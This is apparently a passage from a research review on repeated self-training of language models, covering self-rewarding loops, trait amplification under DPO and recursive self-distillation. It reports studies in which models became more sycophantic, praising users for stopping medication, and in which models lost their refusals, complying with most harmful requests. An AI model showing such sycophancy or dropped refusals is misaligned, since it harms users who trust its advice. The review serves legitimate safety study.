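If a model accepts its wrong answers as readily as its right ones, ψ equals φ and the filter achieves nothing. Self-judging loops have still produced gains, at least for a few rounds. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights went through three rounds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. In the second and third, the latest model scored its own fresh answers and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. The model improved at both following instructions and judging, and it overtook an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers.

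The gains may not last. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) includes a self-judging loop starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its win rate on the same test rose from 20.3% after one round to 21.8% after two, then fell to 16.9%. The loop used the same prompts in every round, and new prompts might have delayed the decline.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical guarantee for such loops. They simplify the judge: an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Putting this reward into the RLHF solution makes the next model's probabilities proportional to

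π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β equal to 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Two answers at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%, then to 84% and 16%, then to 96% and 4%. Fu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the model becomes confident in its favourite answer even if it starts out uncertain, because the influence of the first model fades exponentially. The proof covers the model's confidence and consistency, not whether its answers are correct. If the right answer started at 40%, three rounds would reduce it to 4%. The guarantee is useful when the model's favourite answers are mostly right, which a developer would have to establish separately.

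Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) removed human questions as well in *On-Policy Self-Training*. Their model received only topic names, such as "abstract algebra", and wrote a question, a line of reasoning and an answer for each. It kept a question only if it reached the same answer in a fresh attempt and after rewording the question. It then discarded questions that it always answered correctly by its own standard. Training used self-distillation, with the reasoning and answer as the hint. Each round used new questions and started from the previous round's weights.

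Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, when it answered immediately. When it could reason first, training raised its score only from 69.9% to 71.1%. Most of the gain in immediate answers therefore probably came from knowledge that the model already had but failed to use without reasoning. Immediate-answer accuracy peaked after seven rounds and was about 46% after both 12 and 20. Sick and colleagues compared the settings on MMLU itself, so the peak somewhat overstates the improvement.

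The method tolerates errors well. Without filters, it scored 42.7%, and replacing three quarters of the answers with wrong ones lowered this to 40.8%. With the same data, the score for supervised fine-tuning fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, which is below the score without any training. A model that sees a hint still relies on its own knowledge, so it can partly ignore a bad one. But if the model makes the same error consistently, that error passes every check. Training can also weaken abilities outside the chosen topics. Training on three areas at once lowered accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems from 56.5% to 51.6%.

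### Code models that review their own code

Programs should be easier to check than essays because they have to run. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and training continued from that model on the new selection, which replaced the previous one. Two of the models also trained on some ordinary text about code. Some filters used outside checks, which tested either whether a program compiled or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. Others used self-review, in which the model kept the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it or that it rated most highly.

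The table shows the share of attempts that solved problems in HumanEval+, a programming test. For each type of review, it gives the version with the best final score.

| Model | Before | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
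| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every loop did serious damage. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification, and they prove that a reviewer has no effect on training if it gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write. The proof is sound, and it matches the case in which ψ equals φ. The experiment supports the conclusion less well, because self-review did best on this test for three of the four models. On another programming test, two of the models did best with no review.

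The outside checks were weak, because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. By the fifth round, the compile check on Qwen2.5-Coder accepted 90% of programs. Nearly all of those ran, compared with about a third of the programs that the self-reviewing model accepted. But few of the programs that passed the compile check solved the task. Checking each program's behavior with tests would be a fairer trial of outside verification. None of the main conditions trained on human-written code, so some of the decline may come from the training recipe.

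### Higher accuracy, narrower ability

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found that accuracy can rise while other abilities decline, even when answers are checked against known solutions. They call this self-improvement reversal. They first trained their models on human solutions, then had them generate 50 answers to each question. They then trained the models on the correct answers, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with DPO, or by alternating the two methods. Each round continued from the previous round's model and replaced the old answers with new ones.

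Llama-2-7B improved from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K, and most gains levelled off after four or five rounds. In Mistral-7B, which was examined more closely, answers became less varied in wording, in meaning and in the equations they used. A check on the final answer accepts any valid method, but methods that succeed more often still become more common. If a model uses two methods equally often, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 45%, the first is twice as common among the correct answers. After three rounds with the same success rates, it is eight times as common.

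Wu and colleagues also examined the problems that a trained model solved and the first model did not. The first model solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts, so they concluded that training mostly taught it to select answers it could already produce. But this test is easy to pass, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt solves a problem within 64 attempts 99.9% of the time. Blind guessing does even better on multiple-choice questions with five options. Training that turns a 10% chance into a reliable answer is still a real improvement for users who ask only once.

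Wu and colleagues then tested the models trained on GSM8K on harder algebra problems. Training on correct answers, alone or in alternation with DPO, lowered their scores, while DPO alone raised them. Wu and colleagues argue that the improvement from DPO sacrificed performance on the hardest problems. Their measure divides the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems by the accuracy on easy ones. If easy accuracy rises from 40% to 50% and hard accuracy stays at 10%, the measure worsens from 75% to 80%, even though accuracy has not fallen on either group. The result shows that the gain was uneven, as in Luo and colleagues' skill estimates, but does not by itself show that the models got worse at hard problems.

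Pass@k, which measures success within k attempts, is not a substitute for measuring diversity. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared two training methods that moved three diversity measures in opposite directions, but found no difference beyond noise in pass@8 or pass@32 on GSM8K. The paper also reports losses outside the training material. Wu and colleagues suspected that lower diversity caused such losses in their own models, but the paper does not establish that it caused the losses it reports.

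Accuracy on the training task can collapse as well. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competitive programming with reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the data and objective had not changed. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed the much better one at step 50.

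### Editing human text instead of replacing it

A developer can also have the model make small changes to human writing instead of generating whole texts. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) first measured the harm from generated text in a single round of pretraining without a verifier. Average perplexity on one group of human texts rose from 21 with no generated text in the training data to 52 with only generated text.

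Zhu and colleagues' alternative, ToEdit, uses a language model to compute the probability of each token in human text. It resamples the high-probability tokens from the model's predictions and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves the unusual words that ordinary generation tends to lose. They prove that the error stays below a fixed limit in a linear regression model of repeated editing, and they report better performance in pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

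ToEdit is safe partly because it changes little of the text. If it edits only tokens with a probability of at least 90%, and draws the replacements from the same probabilities, at least nine in ten of those tokens stay the same. ToEdit also needs human text to start from, so it can vary an existing collection but cannot write problems for a skill that the collection lacks.

Luo and colleagues included a version of ToEdit in their comparison, but they applied it to model-generated text, which removes its main advantage. It averaged 71.98 on Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, just above the average for human data. Across all five models, 16 of its 20 scores equal those for human data to two decimal places. Separately trained models would hardly ever produce so many identical scores, so that part of the comparison may contain an error.

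## Seven traits followed over repeated rounds of training

A verifier can keep a training loop accurate, but many tendencies in a model's writing can't be checked against a right answer. For example, a model that flatters its users a little might flatter them more after each round of training on its own replies. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits in language models and followed them through repeated rounds in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In ordinary fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew reliably only under direct preference optimization (DPO) when each round continued from the previous round's model.

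### The traits and the training

The seven traits were:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- hopelessness
- sycophancy, such as praising a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks
- misanthropy, or cynicism about human nature
- misalignment, such as advising someone to put a whole bonus into one start-up
- "NVIDIA bear", pessimism about the chip maker's shares

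The researchers planted a trait by training a model on a small set of machine-written examples. This seed model wrote the data for the next round. The researchers then compared three kinds of training.

In chat training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct learned from answers to questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. In document training, four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion weights continued neutral openings and learned from the resulting documents, which imitated pretraining on the web at a very small scale. Document training covered only the bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear traits. In DPO, which covered four of the traits, Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned from pairs of answers. Each round's text replaced the previous round's, and no verifier checked it. Chat and document training normally used a reset start, and the researchers tried DPO with both starts.

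GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100 for both the trait and coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if its trait score in any round from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seed model's. This margin excludes most changes caused by noise in the judge's scores, but a run cannot count as amplification if its seed model scores above 85.

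### Copying a trait from round to round

In document training, 12 of 270 runs met the threshold. Bliss and misalignment grew in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model when each round used 30 documents, but held steady or faded when each round used 50.

Chat training was just as sensitive. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new answers per round, the lucky trait grew nearly to the top of the scale, but with 26 seed examples it dropped almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger samples made the traits more stable. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in one set of runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

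Chance probably explains part of this, since a few large rises are unsurprising in loops with tiny samples. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and over six rounds such errors can add up to more than 20 points. With 1,000 answers, the typical error is 1.6 points.

Chance cannot explain all of it, however. Roe and colleagues repeated some of the amplifying chat runs with new random seeds. When they kept the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, including 20 of 30 for hopelessness with a reset start. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 did. That second figure offers only limited reassurance, because a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait, leaving little or nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 seed examples to 16 was enough to move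 the trait score from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold.

### Why the starting weights matter

In the DPO loop, the preferred answer in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original one. This simulates a public that always prefers the newest version. With a continued start and at least 80 pairs per round, the lucky trait grew at every KL penalty strength tested. Bliss also grew strongly and misanthropy moderately, but misalignment barely rose. With a reset start, lucky and misanthropy stayed close to the original model's level.

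A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Sort answers into those with the trait and those without, and let L be the trait's lead, meaning how far its log-odds in the latest model exceed those in the original. If DPO trained to its exact optimum, the new model would give each answer a probability proportional to

π_start · ( π_latest / π_original )^(1/β)

where π_start is the model from which the round begins. Training therefore adds a multiple of L to whatever lead the starting model already has. Call that multiple k. With a reset start the starting lead is zero, and the new lead is

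k · L

With a continued start, the starting model is the latest model, so the new lead is

L + k · L = (1 + k) · L

A continued start therefore amplifies the trait for any positive k, but a reset start does so only if k is greater than 1. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers show the trait, the seed model's lead is 1, and k is 0.5.

| Start of each round | Seed model | Next round | Second | Third |
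|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 23% | 15% | 12% | 11% |
| Continued | 23% | 33% | 51% | 76% |

The KL penalty does not stop the trait from growing when each round of training starts from the previous round's model. The penalty measures distance only from that model, which already includes the growth from earlier rounds.

At the exact optimum, k equals 1/β, which would be between 2.5 and 40 for the values Roe and colleagues used, so even a reset start would amplify the trait. This did not happen because each round made a single pass through 40 to 160 pairs, which moves a model only a short way towards the optimum. When the researchers used 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, the trait grew somewhat from a reset start, then stopped growing after the second round. A plateau is expected because a limited number of updates can move a model only so far from its original weights.

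Training without resetting the model between rounds is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when they ran document training this way, and in chat training it hardly changed the pattern for hopelessness. When a model imitates an unfiltered sample of its own text, the average gradient is zero because the model already gives that text the right probabilities, so only sampling error changes the model. DPO compares two different models, so its updates still have a consistent direction.

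That push can take a model far beyond the examples. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a single round of training on fixed pairs of answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After imitating answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. The same effect can also improve a model. When an 8-billion-weight Llama model learned to prefer its own answers to those of a weaker model from the same family, its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas imitating its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

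### Amplified traits and broken text

Amplification usually made the writing worse. In the chat run for the lucky trait, the final model scored close to the maximum, but its answers were mostly rows of luck-related emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the question. In the document runs, amplifying misalignment reduced the output to a string of short insults. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural shield, since gibberish is unlikely to spread a model's views very far.

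Under DPO, model collapse does little to stop a trait from growing. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of the runs where the lucky trait grew, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth round. The branching factor, the effective number of choices at each token, rose along with the trait, so these models had not settled on a few stock replies. It fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence collapsed.

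Sycophancy is the more worrying exception, because it stayed fluent even in chat training. The amplified models praised users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery, and never advised against either. Their praise was repetitive ("You're not just X, you're Y"), but a user who enjoys it may not mind. Incoherence makes extreme amplification easier to notice, but a developer could still release a model after two or three rounds, when the trait has grown and the text still reads well.

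### What the scores can miss

The scores are limited measures, because twelve questions cover only a small part of any trait. For the NVIDIA bear trait, the questions were about topics such as houseplants and road trips, and the judge scored general caution, because the researchers thought a view about one company was too narrow to survive many rounds. The results for this trait therefore reflect cautious advice more than views on NVIDIA shares.

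The judge also rates only a model's written output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also examined the models' internals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls, had it continue number sequences, and removed every output that contained a word. Each round then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the latest numbers and used it to generate the next set. Across three such chains, the share of answers about favourite animals that mentioned an owl fell from 100% to 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten. None of the original model's 300 answers mentioned an owl.

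When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction used in training, the tenth-round models stopped mentioning owls. Yet on every question, their internal activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the owl-loving models. Adding a tenth-round model's shift to the original model, before fine-tuning, made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the system prompt. A trait that seems to have faded may therefore still be present and appear only in the right context. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the first model in each produced plenty of usable numbers, so the speed of the decline may not be typical.

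Roe and colleagues' loop is also much simpler than a commercial one. They tested DPO only on a model with four billion weights, used at most a few hundred pairs per round in most runs, and planted each trait. Real users do not always prefer the newest model, and many would stop preferring it once its optimism became absurd. But real preferences can reward a trait directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a verbal tic that spread this way. OpenAI had rewarded a playful style in a "Nerdy" personality, and some of the rewarded answers contained the tic. The tic then appeared more often in the model's outputs, some of which became supervised fine-tuning data, and it spread beyond that personality. This happened without a planted trait or DPO on the latest model's answers.

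### Leanings that were there from the start

Earlier research on political bias seems to contradict the finding that imitation seldom amplifies anything. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then continued passages from those articles, and its text replaced the training data in each of ten rounds. No verifier checked it. They do not specify which weights each round started from.

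A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before any fine-tuning, 53.7% after training on the balanced set, and 67.6% at the peak in the sixth round. Mixing in 10% of the original articles lowered the final figure to 41.9%, and accumulating all the data lowered it to 42.7%.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-2 write its articles with a deterministic method, which probably contributed to the rise because it can exaggerate a slight leaning, as beam search can. Roe and colleagues, by contrast, sampled their answers. The late-round labels are also doubtful. The classifier gave one tenth-round article a 58% chance of being right-leaning, even though the article repeats "the president" dozens of times.

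In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues began with only centrist articles. The centrist share of the model's output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even though they kept 10% of the original articles in every round. They conclude that real data can prevent model collapse without preventing the growth of bias. But all the articles they kept were centrist, so a perfect copy of the training data would be 100% centrist. The rise may only mean that the model matched its training data more closely.

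They also argue that bias and declining quality have different causes inside the network, because 3,243 neurons tracked bias and 1,033 tracked quality, but only 389 tracked both. GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons of the kind they examined, so two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 by chance. The actual overlap is slightly larger, so it does not show that the two problems involve separate parts of the model.

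The theory of iterated learning suggests why planted traits and older leanings might behave differently. Cognitive scientists developed it to explain how languages change when each learner learns from the last. A learner begins with a prior, P₀(h), which says how plausible each hypothesis h is before any evidence. After seeing data d, its belief is proportional to

P(d | h) · P₀(h)

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that if every learner has the same prior and teaches the next from its most probable hypothesis, the chain ends at a peak of the prior, whatever data it began with. Guo, Wu and Yiu note that if learners instead draw a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs, the chain converges to the prior itself. If the prior gives two hypotheses probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first kind of chain always ends with the more likely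 one, while learners in the second kind hold it 60% of the time.

With a reset start, the original model is the prior in every round. A planted trait is present only in the data, so under either rule the chain should tend to lose it, as most of Roe and colleagues' small-sample runs did. A bias already in the original model is part of the prior, so it should persist or grow. The gender gap that Proskurina and colleagues measured was such a bias, and it widened at first with both reset and continued starts. Language models are not exact Bayesian learners, but this is a good reason not to assume that resetting protects against biases the original model already has.

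Selecting among a model's outputs can change the traits it ends up with after repeated training. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with repeated DPO on its own fresh answers, which another language model ranked by helpfulness. Each update continued from the last. The answers became more helpful but also much longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, although too strong a preference for short answers made the trained model less helpful. Developers can use such instructions only against biases they have noticed.

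### Restarting between rounds

Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another's weights. They also advise developers who keep updating a deployed model to watch for unwanted traits that people tend to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. As a next step, they suggest alternating DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated data set. This might pull the model back between rounds, but they have not tested it.

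Restarting from the original model discards whatever useful changes the earlier rounds made to the weights. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model, for example, improved over successive rounds of DPO. A developer who restarts could try to recover those gains by training longer on more preference pairs. But longer training raises k, and the 600-pair runs suggest that some of the amplification would then return.

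## Self-distillation: less forgetting, but refusals can erode

In self-distillation, a model learns to make the same predictions without a hint as it makes with one. This lets training continue from the latest weights while keeping the model fairly close to where it started. Most tests suggest that self-distillation preserves general abilities well, but in one recent experiment, models that repeatedly learned from their own safe answers ended up complying with nearly every harmful request.

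### One model in two roles

The same model acts as student and teacher. The student sees only a prompt x, while the teacher sees the prompt and a hint f, such as a worked solution. In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer y, and training then reduces

Σ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where the sum runs over the positions t in the answer, y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and each π is a distribution over the next token. Each update treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the hint.

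In off-policy self-distillation, the teacher writes the answer with access to the hint, and the teacher and student distributions swap places in the KL formula. In practice, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one direction of KL uses samples from the target and the other uses samples from the model in training. On-policy training therefore corrects the model on text it would write, while off-policy training can pull it towards text it would seldom produce.

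### New skills with little forgetting

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, medical questions and software tool use. The hint for each prompt was a correct demonstration. The student's new answers replaced its earlier ones without being checked by a verifier, and training continued from the current weights. They measured forgetting using the average score on six tests of general ability, which was 65.5 before training.

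| Task | New task, before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | General ability after fine-tuning | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than supervised fine-tuning and lowered the model's average score on general abilities by at most one point. Instruction following dropped more, from 74.3 to 66.8 after the chemistry training, but fine-tuning reduced it to 35.3. When one model learned all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, whereas with fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began.

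The method needs a model that can make good use of a hint. On the chemistry task, a 3-billion-parameter model learned less from self-distillation than from fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model scored seven points higher with self-distillation than with fine-tuning. Self-distillation also took about four times as long to train. None of the six general tests measured refusals, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

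### Why the model's own samples help

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), offers an explanation. It compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, training dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science and tool use. The reinforcement learning used fresh answers, a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, with each update continuing from the last. It improved the new skills with almost no forgetting, whereas supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores only by degrading older abilities.

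To find out why, they pretrained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so there were many ways to get everything right. Suppose that, when shown a 4, the network originally gives "4" a probability of 69%, "2" a probability of 1% and odd digits the remaining 30%. Ruling out the odd digits and scaling up the other two in proportion gives a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original, while always answering "2" gives 4.6. Both solutions are perfectly accurate, but reinforcement learning tends to find the first because the network hardly ever samples a "2" for training to reward.

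Forgetting on the clothing pictures closely tracked the KL divergence on the digits. A curve based on that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, which fits Niu and colleagues' finding that distance in weights predicts forgetting poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned the small network on fixed labels chosen to be fully correct with the smallest possible divergence, and it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to help because it finds a solution with low divergence, which a developer could in principle find by other means.

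Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on another model's answers, but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights, using an automatic checker to score the answers. On arithmetic puzzles, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a larger model's answers raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered the average on other tests by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tests. Where they measured KL, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. In one model, a divergence of 3.0 came with a loss of 14.0 points, while a divergence of 9.2 came with a smaller loss of 11.9 points.

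Their experiments also show that the text has to be recent. Training on correct answers sampled once from the original model caused severe forgetting. Sampling new answers from the latest weights at the start of each pass prevented most of it. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests among the abilities a model might lose, but their main measure averages these with the other tests, so it could hide a change in refusals.

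### What else a hint can teach

A hint changes how a model writes as well as what it gets right. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the hint was a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Given the full solution, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote answers averaging 1,873 tokens instead of 13,054, and used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 9 times per answer instead of 183. The teacher had no reason to express doubt, because its prompt already contained the solution.

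The student learned to answer with that confidence without having the knowledge behind it. Supervised fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written with the hint lowered the model's score on a set of competition problems from 54.8% to 20.2%, while fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without the hint lowered it only to 51.0%. On-policy self-distillation, with fresh answers, continued training and the original model as a fixed teacher, reduced accuracy on those problems by about 40%, so training a model on its own samples evidently doesn't protect every ability.

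Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues noticed a milder side effect, in which their student sometimes began with a phrase like "Based on the text..." although it had been given no text. They suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. Much of a chat model's refusal behaviour also seems to lie in the opening of its answers.

### Harmless hints and harmful answers

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested hints that gave the model no reason to become less safe. They used Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B with 20 harmful prompts that both models initially refused or answered safely. In each update, the model wrote one new answer and learned from it, and the updated model was both student and teacher for the next update. No verifier checked the answers, and each new answer replaced the previous one.

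One hint was the word "Excellent", another was a remark about liking owls, and a third, used as a control, told the model not to help with the request. The researchers then measured compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that included none of the training prompts.

With "Excellent" as the hint, off-policy training raised compliance from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 after only four passes through the 20 prompts, and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 after six. With the owl remark, it raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. On-policy training generally raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% with "Excellent", though Qwen3 reached 73% with the owl remark. The control hint lowered compliance or left it about the same.

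Two further controls suggest that the loop is the cause. Compliance fell slightly after ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answers that the original models wrote when given the hint. It also did not rise after off-policy self-distillation with the original model as a permanent teacher. The second control reused the same 20 answers throughout, so it can't separate the effect of updating the teacher from the effect of writing new answers. But it shows that the prompts and the hint were not enough by themselves to raise compliance.

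The damaged models scored as well as before on GSM8K and IFEval, so a developer who tested only mathematics and instruction following would have missed the damage.

### Simulated users and larger models

Because a fixed compliment is unusual training feedback, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also had Qwen3 8B play a user. This user was either an enthusiastic learner or a practical person who valued useful answers, and was told in both cases to accept refusals. The user praised the answer after reading it in on-policy training, and stated a harmless style preference before the model answered in off-policy training. With the rest of the loop unchanged, Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 55% on-policy and 64% off-policy.

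This is closer to how a company might train on conversations, but the on-policy user had to be positive about everything. The early praise for refusals was harmless. Once the model began to give unsafe answers, the user praised those too, which may not have been harmless. A real user might object to unsafe answers, and a developer could filter out praise for them.

The effect also grew with model size. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, off-policy training with "Excellent" reduced compliance slightly in the smallest model and increased it more in each larger one. In the largest, compliance rose by 64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench. Larger models respond more strongly to hints, which may give the student more to learn from. They also tended to start with lower compliance, so it had more room to rise.

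### How small shifts could compound

The researchers suspect that the hint slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's first tokens, and that repeated training amplifies the change. When they compared the trained Qwen3 model with the original, the KL divergence grew with each pass and was concentrated in those tokens. This agrees with the earlier evidence for shallow safety alignment.

A simplified example shows why the choice of teacher would matter. Suppose the odds of an opening that leads to compliance are 1 to 999, the hint doubles them, and the student matches its teacher exactly after each round. If the teacher is always the original model with the hint, the student's odds stay at 2 to 999 after every round. If the teacher is the latest model with the hint, and the hint still doubles the odds, they reach 2^k to 999 after k rounds.

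| Rounds | Original model as teacher | Latest model as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 51% |
| 15 | 0.2% | 97% |

A hint that halved the odds each round would drive them towards zero, as we would expect from the control. Continued DPO amplified planted traits for a similar reason.

However, the original models did not become more compliant when the researchers added either "Excellent" or the owl remark to the benchmark requests. This does not rule out the explanation, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% would be too small to notice in that test. But the first shift may only have made the usual refusal openings less likely, without favouring compliance. In on-policy training, for instance, the teacher's context included "Excellent" after the student's first answer, and people seldom respond to a compliment by refusing again.

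The measurements show where the model changed but don't establish that those changes caused it to comply. A more direct test would repeat the loop with the first few tokens excluded from the loss. If compliance still rose, the opening alone could not explain the increase.

### The worst checkpoint

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the model from every pass on a held-out set of harmful requests and reported the checkpoint with the highest combined misalignment score. The 94% and 97% figures therefore describe each model near its worst, not what a developer would find after an arbitrary number of passes. They seem to have chosen the checkpoint for the control hint the same way, so the selection does not explain the difference between the hints.

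With enough training, the models' answers turned into degenerate text, such as repetitions of the feedback. The researchers excluded any checkpoint at which more than 5% of answers were degenerate. This was sensible because a judge might mistake nonsense for compliance. In the remaining checkpoints, refusals disappeared while the models could still write coherently. A developer who looked only at the end of a long run might see the nonsense and miss the earlier loss of refusals.

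SORRY-Bench also records only whether a model complied, which can overstate the harm. The researchers' second test, StrongREJECT, scores how harmful the answers are. Off-policy training on only harmless prompts, which the researchers had chosen for their effect, raised Qwen3's compliance to 83%, but its StrongREJECT score reached only 24%. Many of the answers may have complied without offering much help. In the largest Qwen3 model, though, the StrongREJECT score rose by 65 points, which indicates that its answers became much more harmful.

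### Harmless and mixed prompts

Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts caused no misalignment in preliminary tests. This limit matters because most developers would not build a training set entirely from harmful requests. But mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones did not reliably protect the models. The table shows SORRY-Bench compliance after training on different mixtures of 20 prompts, with "Excellent" as the hint.

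| Harmful prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 88.3% | 48.6% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| 10 of 20 | 83.6% | 48.1% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| 5 of 20 | 71.7% | 14.0% | 89.6% | 74.9% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that the mixtures did less damage than harmful prompts alone. For on-policy Phi-4, however, all three mixtures produced more compliance than the 47% to 57% range for harmful prompts alone. The runs used different training settings, and each mixture result comes from one trained model, so the results do not show that adding harmless prompts increases compliance. They do suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the settings.

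Another of their tests casts doubt on the safety of harmless prompts. The researchers trained repeatedly on the 20 harmless prompts that their own risk score rated safest. Qwen3 became slightly less compliant, but Phi-4's compliance rose from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. Random harmless prompts may usually be safe, but a preliminary test is weak evidence for relying on them, especially when even the prompts rated safest can increase compliance.

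### Self-distillation that strengthens refusals

The same technique can make a model safer if the hint encourages refusal. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher one instruction encouraging refusal for harmful requests and another encouraging help for harmless ones. The original model remained the teacher throughout. The student wrote fresh answers without seeing either instruction, no verifier filtered those answers, and training continued from the student's latest weights.

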